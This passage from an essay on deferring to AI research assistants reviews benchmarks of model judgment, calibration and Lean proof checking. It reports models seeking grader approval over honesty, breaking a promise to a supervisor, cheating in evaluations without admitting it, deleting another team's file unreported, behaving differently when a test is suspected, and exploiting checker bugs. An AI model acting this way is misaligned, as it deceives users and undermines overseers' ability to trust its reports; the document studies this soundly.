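Published test scores can also mislead when a model has had access to the answers. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes Goldman's definition of an expert, which requires both a large fund of knowledge and the skill to apply it to "new questions in the domain". If a model saw a test's questions and answers in training, a high score may reflect only the knowledge. An agent can also find the answers during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Kelly and colleagues keep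 432 of their questions private to guard against models seeing them in training. The researcher can likewise test a model on unpublished proofs, preferably ones containing mistakes that she or her colleagues really made.

### Stated confidence

An assistant that reports how confident it is can help a researcher decide which answers to check, provided it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To test this, she can group the answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. If the assistant was right on only 14 of the 20 answers it gave with 90 percent confidence, she should suspect overconfidence, because a well-calibrated assistant would get 14 or fewer right only about one time in ninety.

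Good overall calibration isn't enough. Suppose the assistant gives 95 percent confidence for each of the 200 answers in the table. It is perfectly calibrated on average, since 95 percent of the answers are right, but it is far too confident about experimental design. She also can't use its numbers to find the ten mistakes, because they are all the same. An assistant that gave 98 percent for routine questions and 65 percent for design questions would be calibrated on both and much more useful.

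Hedges such as "I may be misreading this" need the same test. Kelly and colleagues found hedging in 39 percent of the failures they examined from Anthropic's models, 14 percent from Google's and 7 percent from OpenAI's. But they didn't label hedges in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether a hedge is a sign of error. If Anthropic's models hedged in only 5 percent of their correct answers, a hedge would multiply the odds of an error by almost eight, but if they hedged in 39 percent, it would leave the odds unchanged.

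### When there is no answer key

The researcher can settle some design questions by running the experiment, but she has no such test for whether a project is worth three months of work. She has to decide whether the assistant's record on checkable questions is evidence of how well it judges the ones she can't check.

One reason for doubt is that the questions require different skills. Checking a lemma means following a fixed argument, while choosing a project means guessing what an experiment will show and whether anyone will care. Another reason is how models are trained. Developers can reward a model for passing a program's tests or reaching a known answer, but on a question without such a check, they have to reward whatever a person or model judges to be good, which may only look good. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues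 that a model that has learned to seek its grader's approval will pursue what looks correct on such questions, and that if there is no grader at all, nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers want. The paper doesn't test this argument on questions that nobody can check.

Evidence of transfer could come from questions whose answers can be checked later, like the date of Goldman's eclipse. Before each experiment, the researcher could ask the assistant what it expects, seal the prediction and compare it with the result. To test its project advice, she could describe 20 finished but unpublished projects as they looked at the start and ask which ones produced something useful. Tests that compare the research judgment of models and experts do something similar on a larger scale.

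She could also sort the questions she has checked by how long each took to check. Suppose the assistant was right on 97 percent of those that took a minute, 96 percent of those that took a day and 95 percent of those that took a month. That would be some reason to expect reasonable accuracy on questions that would take a year. If the figures were 97, 88 and 70 percent, she should expect worse. The trend can't prove anything about questions that will never have a clear answer, such as how to define lying, but a steep fall would be a good reason not to defer on them.

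A weakness of both tests is that the assistant might behave differently on questions it expects someone to check. Whether it does depends on more than its competence.

### A competent judge may say what pleases

An adviser can know the right answer and give a different one, so a person who defers needs evidence about the adviser's aims as well as its ability. An AI model's aims can simply mean what its answers reliably track, such as the truth, the user's approval or a high score.

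*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured it on mathematical proofs. They used a language model to turn problems from advanced 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements, had an expert review the statements, and then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29 percent of the time. Changes to prompts and training reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

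GPT-5 is several generations old, but its figure can still show how sycophancy affects a verdict. Suppose an assistant approves 95 percent of sound proofs and 29 percent of flawed ones when the researcher presents them as her own. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 95/29, or 3.3, which raises even odds to a 77 percent chance that the proof holds. Its objection has a ratio of 71/5, or 14, which raises even odds to a 93 percent chance of a flaw. So she should give a sycophantic assistant's criticism more weight than its praise. She can measure the effect by submitting the same flawed proofs twice, once as her own and once as a rival's.

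Højmark and colleagues, at the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the two conflicted. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse.

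Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that pushed it to break the promise. The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap also widened between early and late versions on a test in which the model could falsify a report. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

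These versions had no safety training and came from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The 87 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often any released assistant breaks promises. But the experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend on what it predicts will be rewarded, and a researcher who checks only whether its behaviour looks honest in tests would miss this.

Companies and governments have also measured how often released models cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Gemini 4 Hydrogen also scored 17.0 percent on a separate sycophancy test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,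 2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the best ones is uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Goldman's question about interests also applies to the testers. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

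Cheating can also inflate the track record a researcher uses to judge an AI's competence. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited the test environment. On cybersecurity tasks, the cheating rates for five models ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent, the highest being GPT-5.4's, with 67 attempts in 475 runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The models didn't always admit to cheating when asked. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, so a researcher can't infer from a model's good results that its aims are good.

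A low rate in one setting may also not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The researcher needs a new track record for her assistant if she tested it by itself and now uses it in a team of agents.

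### The predatory expert

Imagine a surgeon who is better than anyone at judging who needs an operation. He is usually honest, but when business is slow he exploits the trust his skill has earned and recommends operations to healthy people. Jennifer Lackey calls the general difficulty the Problem of the Predatory Expert, and in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* she raises it against both the original and modified versions of preemption. Preemption seems to leave the patient unable to refuse, as with the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but the surgeon needn't say anything absurd.

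The surgeon may have been right about 98 percent of his patients, but that record doesn't help a patient much once she learns that he needs the money and that she looks easy to persuade. These facts are an undercutting defeater for his advice. His good record comes mainly from cases in which telling the truth also served him, so it can't show what he does when the truth would work against him.

An assistant without ill will can pose the same problem. When a proof has a known answer, the correct judgment is usually also the one that pleases the grader, so an assistant that tracks the truth and one that tracks approval can have equally good records. Their answers may differ when the researcher asks whether her favourite project is worth three months. Evidence of sycophancy or reward-seeking weakens her justification for deferring on such a question, even if the assistant has judged every proof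 correctly for her.

Defenders of preemption have a partial answer. Grundmann lets a layperson use reasons from outside the expert's field, and a surgeon's finances are outside medicine. Hexsel also argues that his restricted version of preemption doesn't leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities. The alignment researcher can likewise stop deferring because of findings about an assistant's honesty, since those findings aren't about the lemma. This works only if someone has made the findings, and many of the surgeon's patients never hear about his finances.

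A more direct reply is that measured accuracy already includes errors caused by sycophancy. If the assistant sometimes approves a flawed proof to please the researcher, each approval counts as a wrong answer and lowers its score. Subtracting something for sycophancy from a measured accuracy of 95 percent would therefore count the same errors twice.

An assistant's track record is a good guide to its overall accuracy if the checked answers are a fair sample of the ones the researcher will rely on. But the average can hide where the errors are concentrated. Suppose she visibly hopes for a certain answer to 5 percent of her questions, the ones she cares most about, and the assistant is wrong on 40 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 97 percent, but its accuracy on those questions is 60 percent.

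The researcher can deal with this case by making her hopes part of the test. She could argue for a conclusion she knows is false, or mix questions with known answers into ordinary work without marking them as tests, and count those answers separately. The record would then reflect the aims that matter, and the reply would be correct for that group of answers.

The possibility that an assistant recognises a test is harder to rule out. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 received instructions in which its grader's preferences conflicted with its users'. It treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code its users wanted. A record of such answers would look excellent even if the model would not side with its users when it saw no sign of a test.

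## How well AI models make each kind of research judgment

Published tests of AI models cover most of the kinds of question a researcher asks her assistant, so she can start there to find out how reliable it is. The tests differ mainly in how the right answer is determined. A physics calculation produces a number and a training experiment produces a score, but it is harder to determine whether a project deserves three months, and most tests of that judgment rely on somebody's opinion.

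### Technical answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. All can be solved with known methods, but a typical problem would take a world expert without AI about a day. Nobody could guess the answers, which are mostly numbers with many digits. With web access and tools for running code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than three dollars per problem. Without the web it solved 46.

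Each agent had one try at each problem. Astra's results on the fifty problems suggest an accuracy of about 89 to 99.9 percent on similar ones. No physicists took the test for comparison, but specialists wrote the answer key, and Astra's disagreements with it are informative for anyone deciding whether to defer. Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems than it had. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer proved correct. Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that asked for an equation producing a given curve. No agent solved it, and the intended solution departs somewhat from the wording of the question.

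So a specialist who gets a different answer from such an agent shouldn't assume the agent is wrong. Even when they agree, both may have made the same mistake, for instance by taking the same faulty formula from the literature, much of which the models seem to have memorised.

Researchers can look for the kinds of mistakes the agents themselves made. Without web access, Astra wrongly dismissed two problems as impossible. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems with or without web access, once used starting values from a relevant paper instead of the ones the question specified.

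Faulty answer keys are common enough that other physicists have studied them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a review in which physics PhD students examined 250 answers marked wrong on four physics benchmarks and decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. Two students separately reviewed 196 of the answers and disagreed on 56, but in 34 of those cases they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, or 11 percent. People who know the subject can usually settle who was wrong about a technical answer, so it is possible to build a good record on such questions.

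### Experiments with a score to improve

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when the problem and the measure of success are fixed. Its eight tasks come from AI development and include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only described experiments and read the reports. A separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions and with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing experiments. Their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

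Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, which roughly means it reached the same score in less than half the chip time. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's efficiency often varies by orders of magnitude between them. Claude Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient as the baseline, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the best expert.

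This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about deference than it seems, because an agent with 40 hours of feedback can try a bad idea, see the score fall and drop it. Its user can then believe the final score without relying on the agent's judgment about the choices that led to it. She defers only if she accepts the agent's judgment before there is a result, or accepts its account of what a result means.

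Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence on how well models predict results and how well they interpret them. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that forecast's accuracy and the limit set by random variation between runs. Models did worse than the experts at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If an assistant reports that a change made the alignment researcher's probe one point more accurate, she should ask how much the accuracy varies between identical runs.

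The test's main weakness is that its tasks come with a fast and accurate score, which real research often lacks, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden, and they might have slowed down too.

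Neither the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' submissions contained a component new to the literature, so this result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people on tasks like these.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) provides the closest comparison in alignment research. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods reduced the failures more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. As with Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, though, the agents worked towards an existing measure. Their success is a good reason to give an assistant a known failure with a trusted test. It is much weaker evidence that an assistant can tell whether the test measures deception, which is closer to what the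 alignment researcher needs to know about her probe.

### Whether a design is sound

Her third question was whether her experiment tests her hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models that kind of question about 1,099 research proposals. The proposals were extracted, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. A proposal counted as sound or unsound based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the paper. The benchmark excludes papers with middling scores or strong disagreement among reviewers, so it should be easier than judging an ordinary batch of proposals.

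On average the models approved 91.8 percent of the sound proposals and 74.0 percent of the unsound ones, so the likelihood ratio of an approval is 91.8/74.0, or 1.24. If a proposal had a 50 percent chance of being sound beforehand, approval raises that chance only to 55 percent. Rejection is more informative, because the models rejected 8.2 percent of the sound proposals and 26.0 percent of the unsound ones. That is a ratio of 0.32, which lowers the chance from 50 to 24 percent.

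Ho and colleagues then told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the chance that a proposal is sound after each verdict, assuming the chance was 50% beforehand.

| Model and prompt | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 55% | 24% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 65% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 58% | 9% |
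| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 70% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 68% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | no approvals | 50% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. They approved sound proposals 18 percentage points more often than unsound ones under the standard prompt, and 16 points more often under the strict one. GPT-5.4 had been among the better judges, but it rejected everything under the strict prompt, so its verdicts carried no information. Opus 4.6, however, improved. A researcher who asks her assistant to be tough will get more objections, but she should give each one less weight, and she can't know how much less until she has tried the same wording on designs she already understands.

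The labels are open to question because the conference reviewers had seen whole papers. They may have marked down a good plan because its authors carried it out badly, in which case a model that approved the plan was right. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw, with only one researcher judging each proposal. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

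The models tested are also old, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to models from early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o rejected only 5.5 percent of the unsound proposals, compared with 64.6 percent for GPT-5.4, so later models may well do better. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how a current assistant would do, but they are a reason to test one on this kind of question.

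### Which project to choose

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them. Each researcher scored proposals alone, discussed them with a partner and then revised the scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

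Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as that researcher 60 percent of the time, the best result of any model. Other researchers who weren't in the discussion would have agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty for each model at about 10 points either way, and nearly all the models scored within that margin of chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test on three newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and the third, Astra, scored below it.

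Some of the models' errors arose because they dwelt on how well each proposal answered its set question, which the instructions had told everyone not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs when the question was hidden. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. A researcher who asks an assistant to compare two projects should therefore ask twice, once in each order.

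### Is expert preference a fair standard?

Nobody carried out the projects in TASTE, so a "right" answer is one that matches an experienced researcher's opinion. Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed about which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Even those who were strongly confident agreed only 59 percent of the time. The estimate of 77 percent applies to researchers who had discussed a proposal, and to unusually clear cases. The models worked alone, and a researcher who also reads two proposals alone can't assume she would do better than Fable 5.

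Noisy labels don't explain the gap between the model and the researchers, though. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher picks it with the same probability *r*, independently of the others. Two researchers will then agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². If they agree 77 percent of the time, *r* is about 87 percent, and a model that matches such labels 60 percent of the time would pick the better proposal about 64 percent of the time. On these assumptions, the noise makes a gap of 23 points look like 17.

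The assumptions favour the researchers. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and if they had learned the same preferences there, they could agree often and still be wrong. There also may not always be a better proposal. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to trace 17 percent of disagreements to a misreading and 9 percent to ignorance of earlier work, both of which are mistakes. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. But 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no experiment could show who was right.

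Opinions about research ideas can also change once someone tries the ideas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than people's. In the second, researchers carried out both kinds of ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

Expert preference is a fair standard for judging whether an assistant can stand in for a knowledgeable colleague, but a weak one for judging whether a project will turn out to be worth doing. A model that disagreed with the experts could in principle be the better judge of a project's worth. However, nobody has shown that any model is, and a researcher needs some positive reason to defer.

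### Judging projects by what came of them

Kanke's own study comes closer to measuring outcomes. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small follow-up experiments for each paper. They ranked the five and forecast whether each would pass a threshold set in advance. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

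The model's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Always taking the experiment the model wrote down first did nearly as well. The model's ranking beat that rule by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15, so the 38 percent is weak evidence of good judgment. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order.

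The forecasts were better, with a Brier score of 0.192, against 0.240 for always predicting the average success rate (lower is better). But a fresh copy of the model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions forecast about as well as the one that had read the code and searched the literature. So an assistant's claim to have looked into a project thoroughly may be little reason to trust its prediction more.

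The auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, so the models could propose worthwhile experiments, even though their rankings were of little help in choosing among them. However, all three auditors were AI models, two of them were also models in the study, and there was no human comparison group. If auditors and agents both favor obvious experiments, as Kanke's results suggest, the 38 percent figure may overstate the agents' performance.

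Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, instead compared models' proposals with the papers that a research community went on to publish. They gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how far the problem, approach and plan of each 2026 paper appeared among the proposals. For the human level, they measured how far these appeared among the other 2026 papers. The proposals reached 18 percent of that level. They often addressed the same problem as a real paper but rarely used the same method.

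A model can match the community's ideas without being right, as the study itself illustrates. Llama 4 Scout, an old model from Meta, matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The reviews are better evidence than the matching. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half proposals and half real papers, without knowing which was which. On average, the proposals scored well below the papers for expected success (50 against 71 out of 100) but close to them for presentation (58 against 62).

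That comparison also favours the papers somewhat, because people had chosen to finish and publish those projects, while nobody had tried the proposals to filter out weak ones. The reviewers also guessed that 86 percent of the proposals came from an AI, which could have affected their scores. Most of the models were small, and all were proposing ideas rather than judging someone else's, so the result applies only loosely to a researcher who asks a leading assistant about her own project.

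### Whole research tasks

Research mixes all these judgments. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, completed about 65 percent of what the group's marking scheme required.

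The next round tested six newer or cheaper models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also favoured their own output over better work by people. An assistant with this bias is a poor judge of whether its own plan is better than the researcher's.

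Epoch AI's staff set the standard for this comparison and did the marking by hand, and it covers only one organisation's work. Hand marking lets them assess things that no program could score, but their own habits also affect the result. A plan could lose marks either because it is bad or because Epoch AI would have done it differently.

### How far the tests explain the pattern

Across these studies, the models appear weaker when what counts as correct is less clearly defined. Part of this decline comes from differences in how the studies tested them. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores almost zero on a physics problem but 50 percent on a choice between two proposals. The studies also used different models, and most of the old or small ones were in the tests of soundness and new ideas.

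Astra could also spend hours on a physics problem and wrote about 18,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem on average, while the models in TASTE typically wrote a few thousand or fewer per comparison. Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest, so more time might have helped it further, although the other models didn't improve consistently with more effort.

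Comparisons that hold more things fixed are more convincing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents when Baig and colleagues tested them, yet both scored near chance on TASTE. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the tasks and models the same but hid the scoring method, and efficiency dropped. This is the most direct evidence that losing clear feedback makes models perform worse, though the drop could still be chance. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues, physicists who work with agents, find that agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is still interesting, and too focused on details that people would find dull, though they say they can't quantify this.

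The studies give researchers good reason to believe the best current models on technical questions of the kinds tested. They also show that a model's skill at such questions poorly predicts its skill at choosing projects. But nobody has measured how often a typical researcher working alone chooses the right projects, so the studies don't show that models are worse at it.

None of the studies covers the alignment researcher's last question, how to conceive of lying. Baig and colleagues mention a dataset in which experts rate arguments about conceptual questions that have no known answer. A high score on it would show that a model agrees with those experts, but other experts might disagree with them on a question like hers.

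## Checking the assistant's reasons

An assistant's approval of an experiment may be worth little on its own, as the tests of design judgment showed. But assistants also give reasons, and whether a reason is good doesn't depend on the assistant's track record. The alignment researcher can check some of those reasons herself.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. She may follow the argument herself, seeing that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows. Or, without following it, she may judge that the speaker argues well, for instance because he has a quick answer to every objection. She stops deferring only if she follows the argument, because she then believes the conclusion for reasons she has assessed. If she only judges that the speaker argues well, she has more evidence about the source, like his credentials, and that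 evidence is weak when the source is a fluent assistant.

A researcher can find it hard to tell whether she has followed the assistant's argument or only feels that she has. One test is whether she would notice a mistake. She could have a second assistant write a copy of the argument with one false step, then try to tell which version is sound. If she can't, she hasn't followed the argument yet.

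### When checking is cheaper than producing

The answers to some research questions, like the solution to a sudoku, are much quicker to check than to find. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how AI models answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in July 2026 by finding a counterexample. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page explanation and asked for a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It arrived four hours later, 1,076 lines long, and he needed less than five minutes to satisfy himself that it was right.

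Some claims are also easier to check than their opposites. The researcher can confirm that a proof fails by looking at one bad step, whereas confirming that it holds requires looking at every step. She can quickly check the assistant's statement that a certain paper already proves her bound, but not its statement that no paper does. So even an assistant whose approval is weak evidence can be very useful as a critic, since she can check each objection without trusting it.

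Reading can also take nearly as much effort as writing. OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to solve optimisation problems even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published messages in which she called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate before any human seemed to have understood it. Reading wouldn't settle some questions at all, such as whether a project is worth three months of work.

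### What a partial check leaves on trust

Most checks are partial. Suppose a proof the assistant has approved has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of five lemmas. The researcher checks four of the lemmas thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. The chance of a flaw falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2 percent, and she now defers to the assistant only about the fifth lemma.

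But people tend to check the easy parts. If the lemma she skipped is the hard one, and 80 percent of flaws would be there, the same work lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10 percent to about 8. Checking the hard lemma alone would have lowered it to about 2.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The Lean theorem prover can check every step of a proof without a human reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the axioms. The kernel applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so the author's reliability doesn't matter.

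The kernel covers only one stage of the work. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) separates the stages: someone has a claim in mind, someone translates it into a formal statement, a person or model looks for a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and someone reports the result. The kernel gives certainty that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

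The reference manual from Lean divides proof attempts into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A model needn't intend harm to belong there, since training that rewards accepted proofs could also reward a trick that gets a bad proof accepted. The manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

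- *Ticks in the editor*: the kernel has accepted a proof of this statement, given everything the file imports.
- *A list of axioms*: the proof and everything it depends on use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no unfinished steps and no extra assumptions.
- *A replay*: a separate tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that slipped a theorem in without a check.
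- *A comparison*: someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes whichever kernels the user has chosen. In its strictest mode it uses several independently written ones.

Even the last check assumes that Lean's logic is sound and that no bug affects all the kernels at once. In July 2026, Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even through comparator (Lean, 2026). The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a repository about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, that exploited the bug and also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker with an unrelated bug. Using two checkers is normally much safer than using one because an accidental error is unlikely to get past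 both, but it doesn't protect against a proof written to exploit a bug in each.

Such cases are rare so far. Three papers in OpenAI's release contained a sign error, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, none of the three came with Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that as of 20 November no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. That is encouraging, but a few weeks is a short time to find a subtle problem.

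### Whether the theorem is the intended one

A more ordinary danger is that Lean has checked the wrong theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Buzzard counts about 38 results, out of the 290 in OpenAI's release with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI published code with each paper and never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

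Checking a theorem's statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. Buzzard spent most of his five minutes checking the statement. He confirmed that the file stated a counterexample and that it used only concepts from mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, whose definitions he trusts. This check is harder when a project defines its own concepts. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a proof with 1,945,081 lines of Lean, and its authors don't expect anyone to read them all. They take responsibility for the theorem's statement, its definitions and its imported results, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the steps of the proof.

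The researcher's own bound shows how much can depend on the statement. Suppose she tests her probe on *n* independent conversations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that with 95 percent probability the probe's true error rate exceeds its test error by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 1,000 independent conversations, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. But if she collected 50 conversations from each of 20 users, and the probe tends to be right about all of a user's conversations or wrong about all of them, her data may amount to only 20 independent observations, which would make the margin 27 points. Lean would accept the proof of the inequality in either case, because its kernel doesn't check how she collected the conversations.

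She should also check that the formal assumptions can all hold at once, because anything follows from assumptions that contradict each other. An example is a theorem that assumes a test set is empty and also has more than 1,000 items. Applying the theorem to a small invented dataset would expose that kind of mistake.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis that had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and return a value between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial varies appreciably from one string to another, then flipping some single bit must change its value appreciably on average, however many bits there are. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random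 inputs can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and sent comments.

Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it. His reasons were that it had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone over it and understood it. He was deferring to Lean and those experts, and hardly at all to the model that found the proof.

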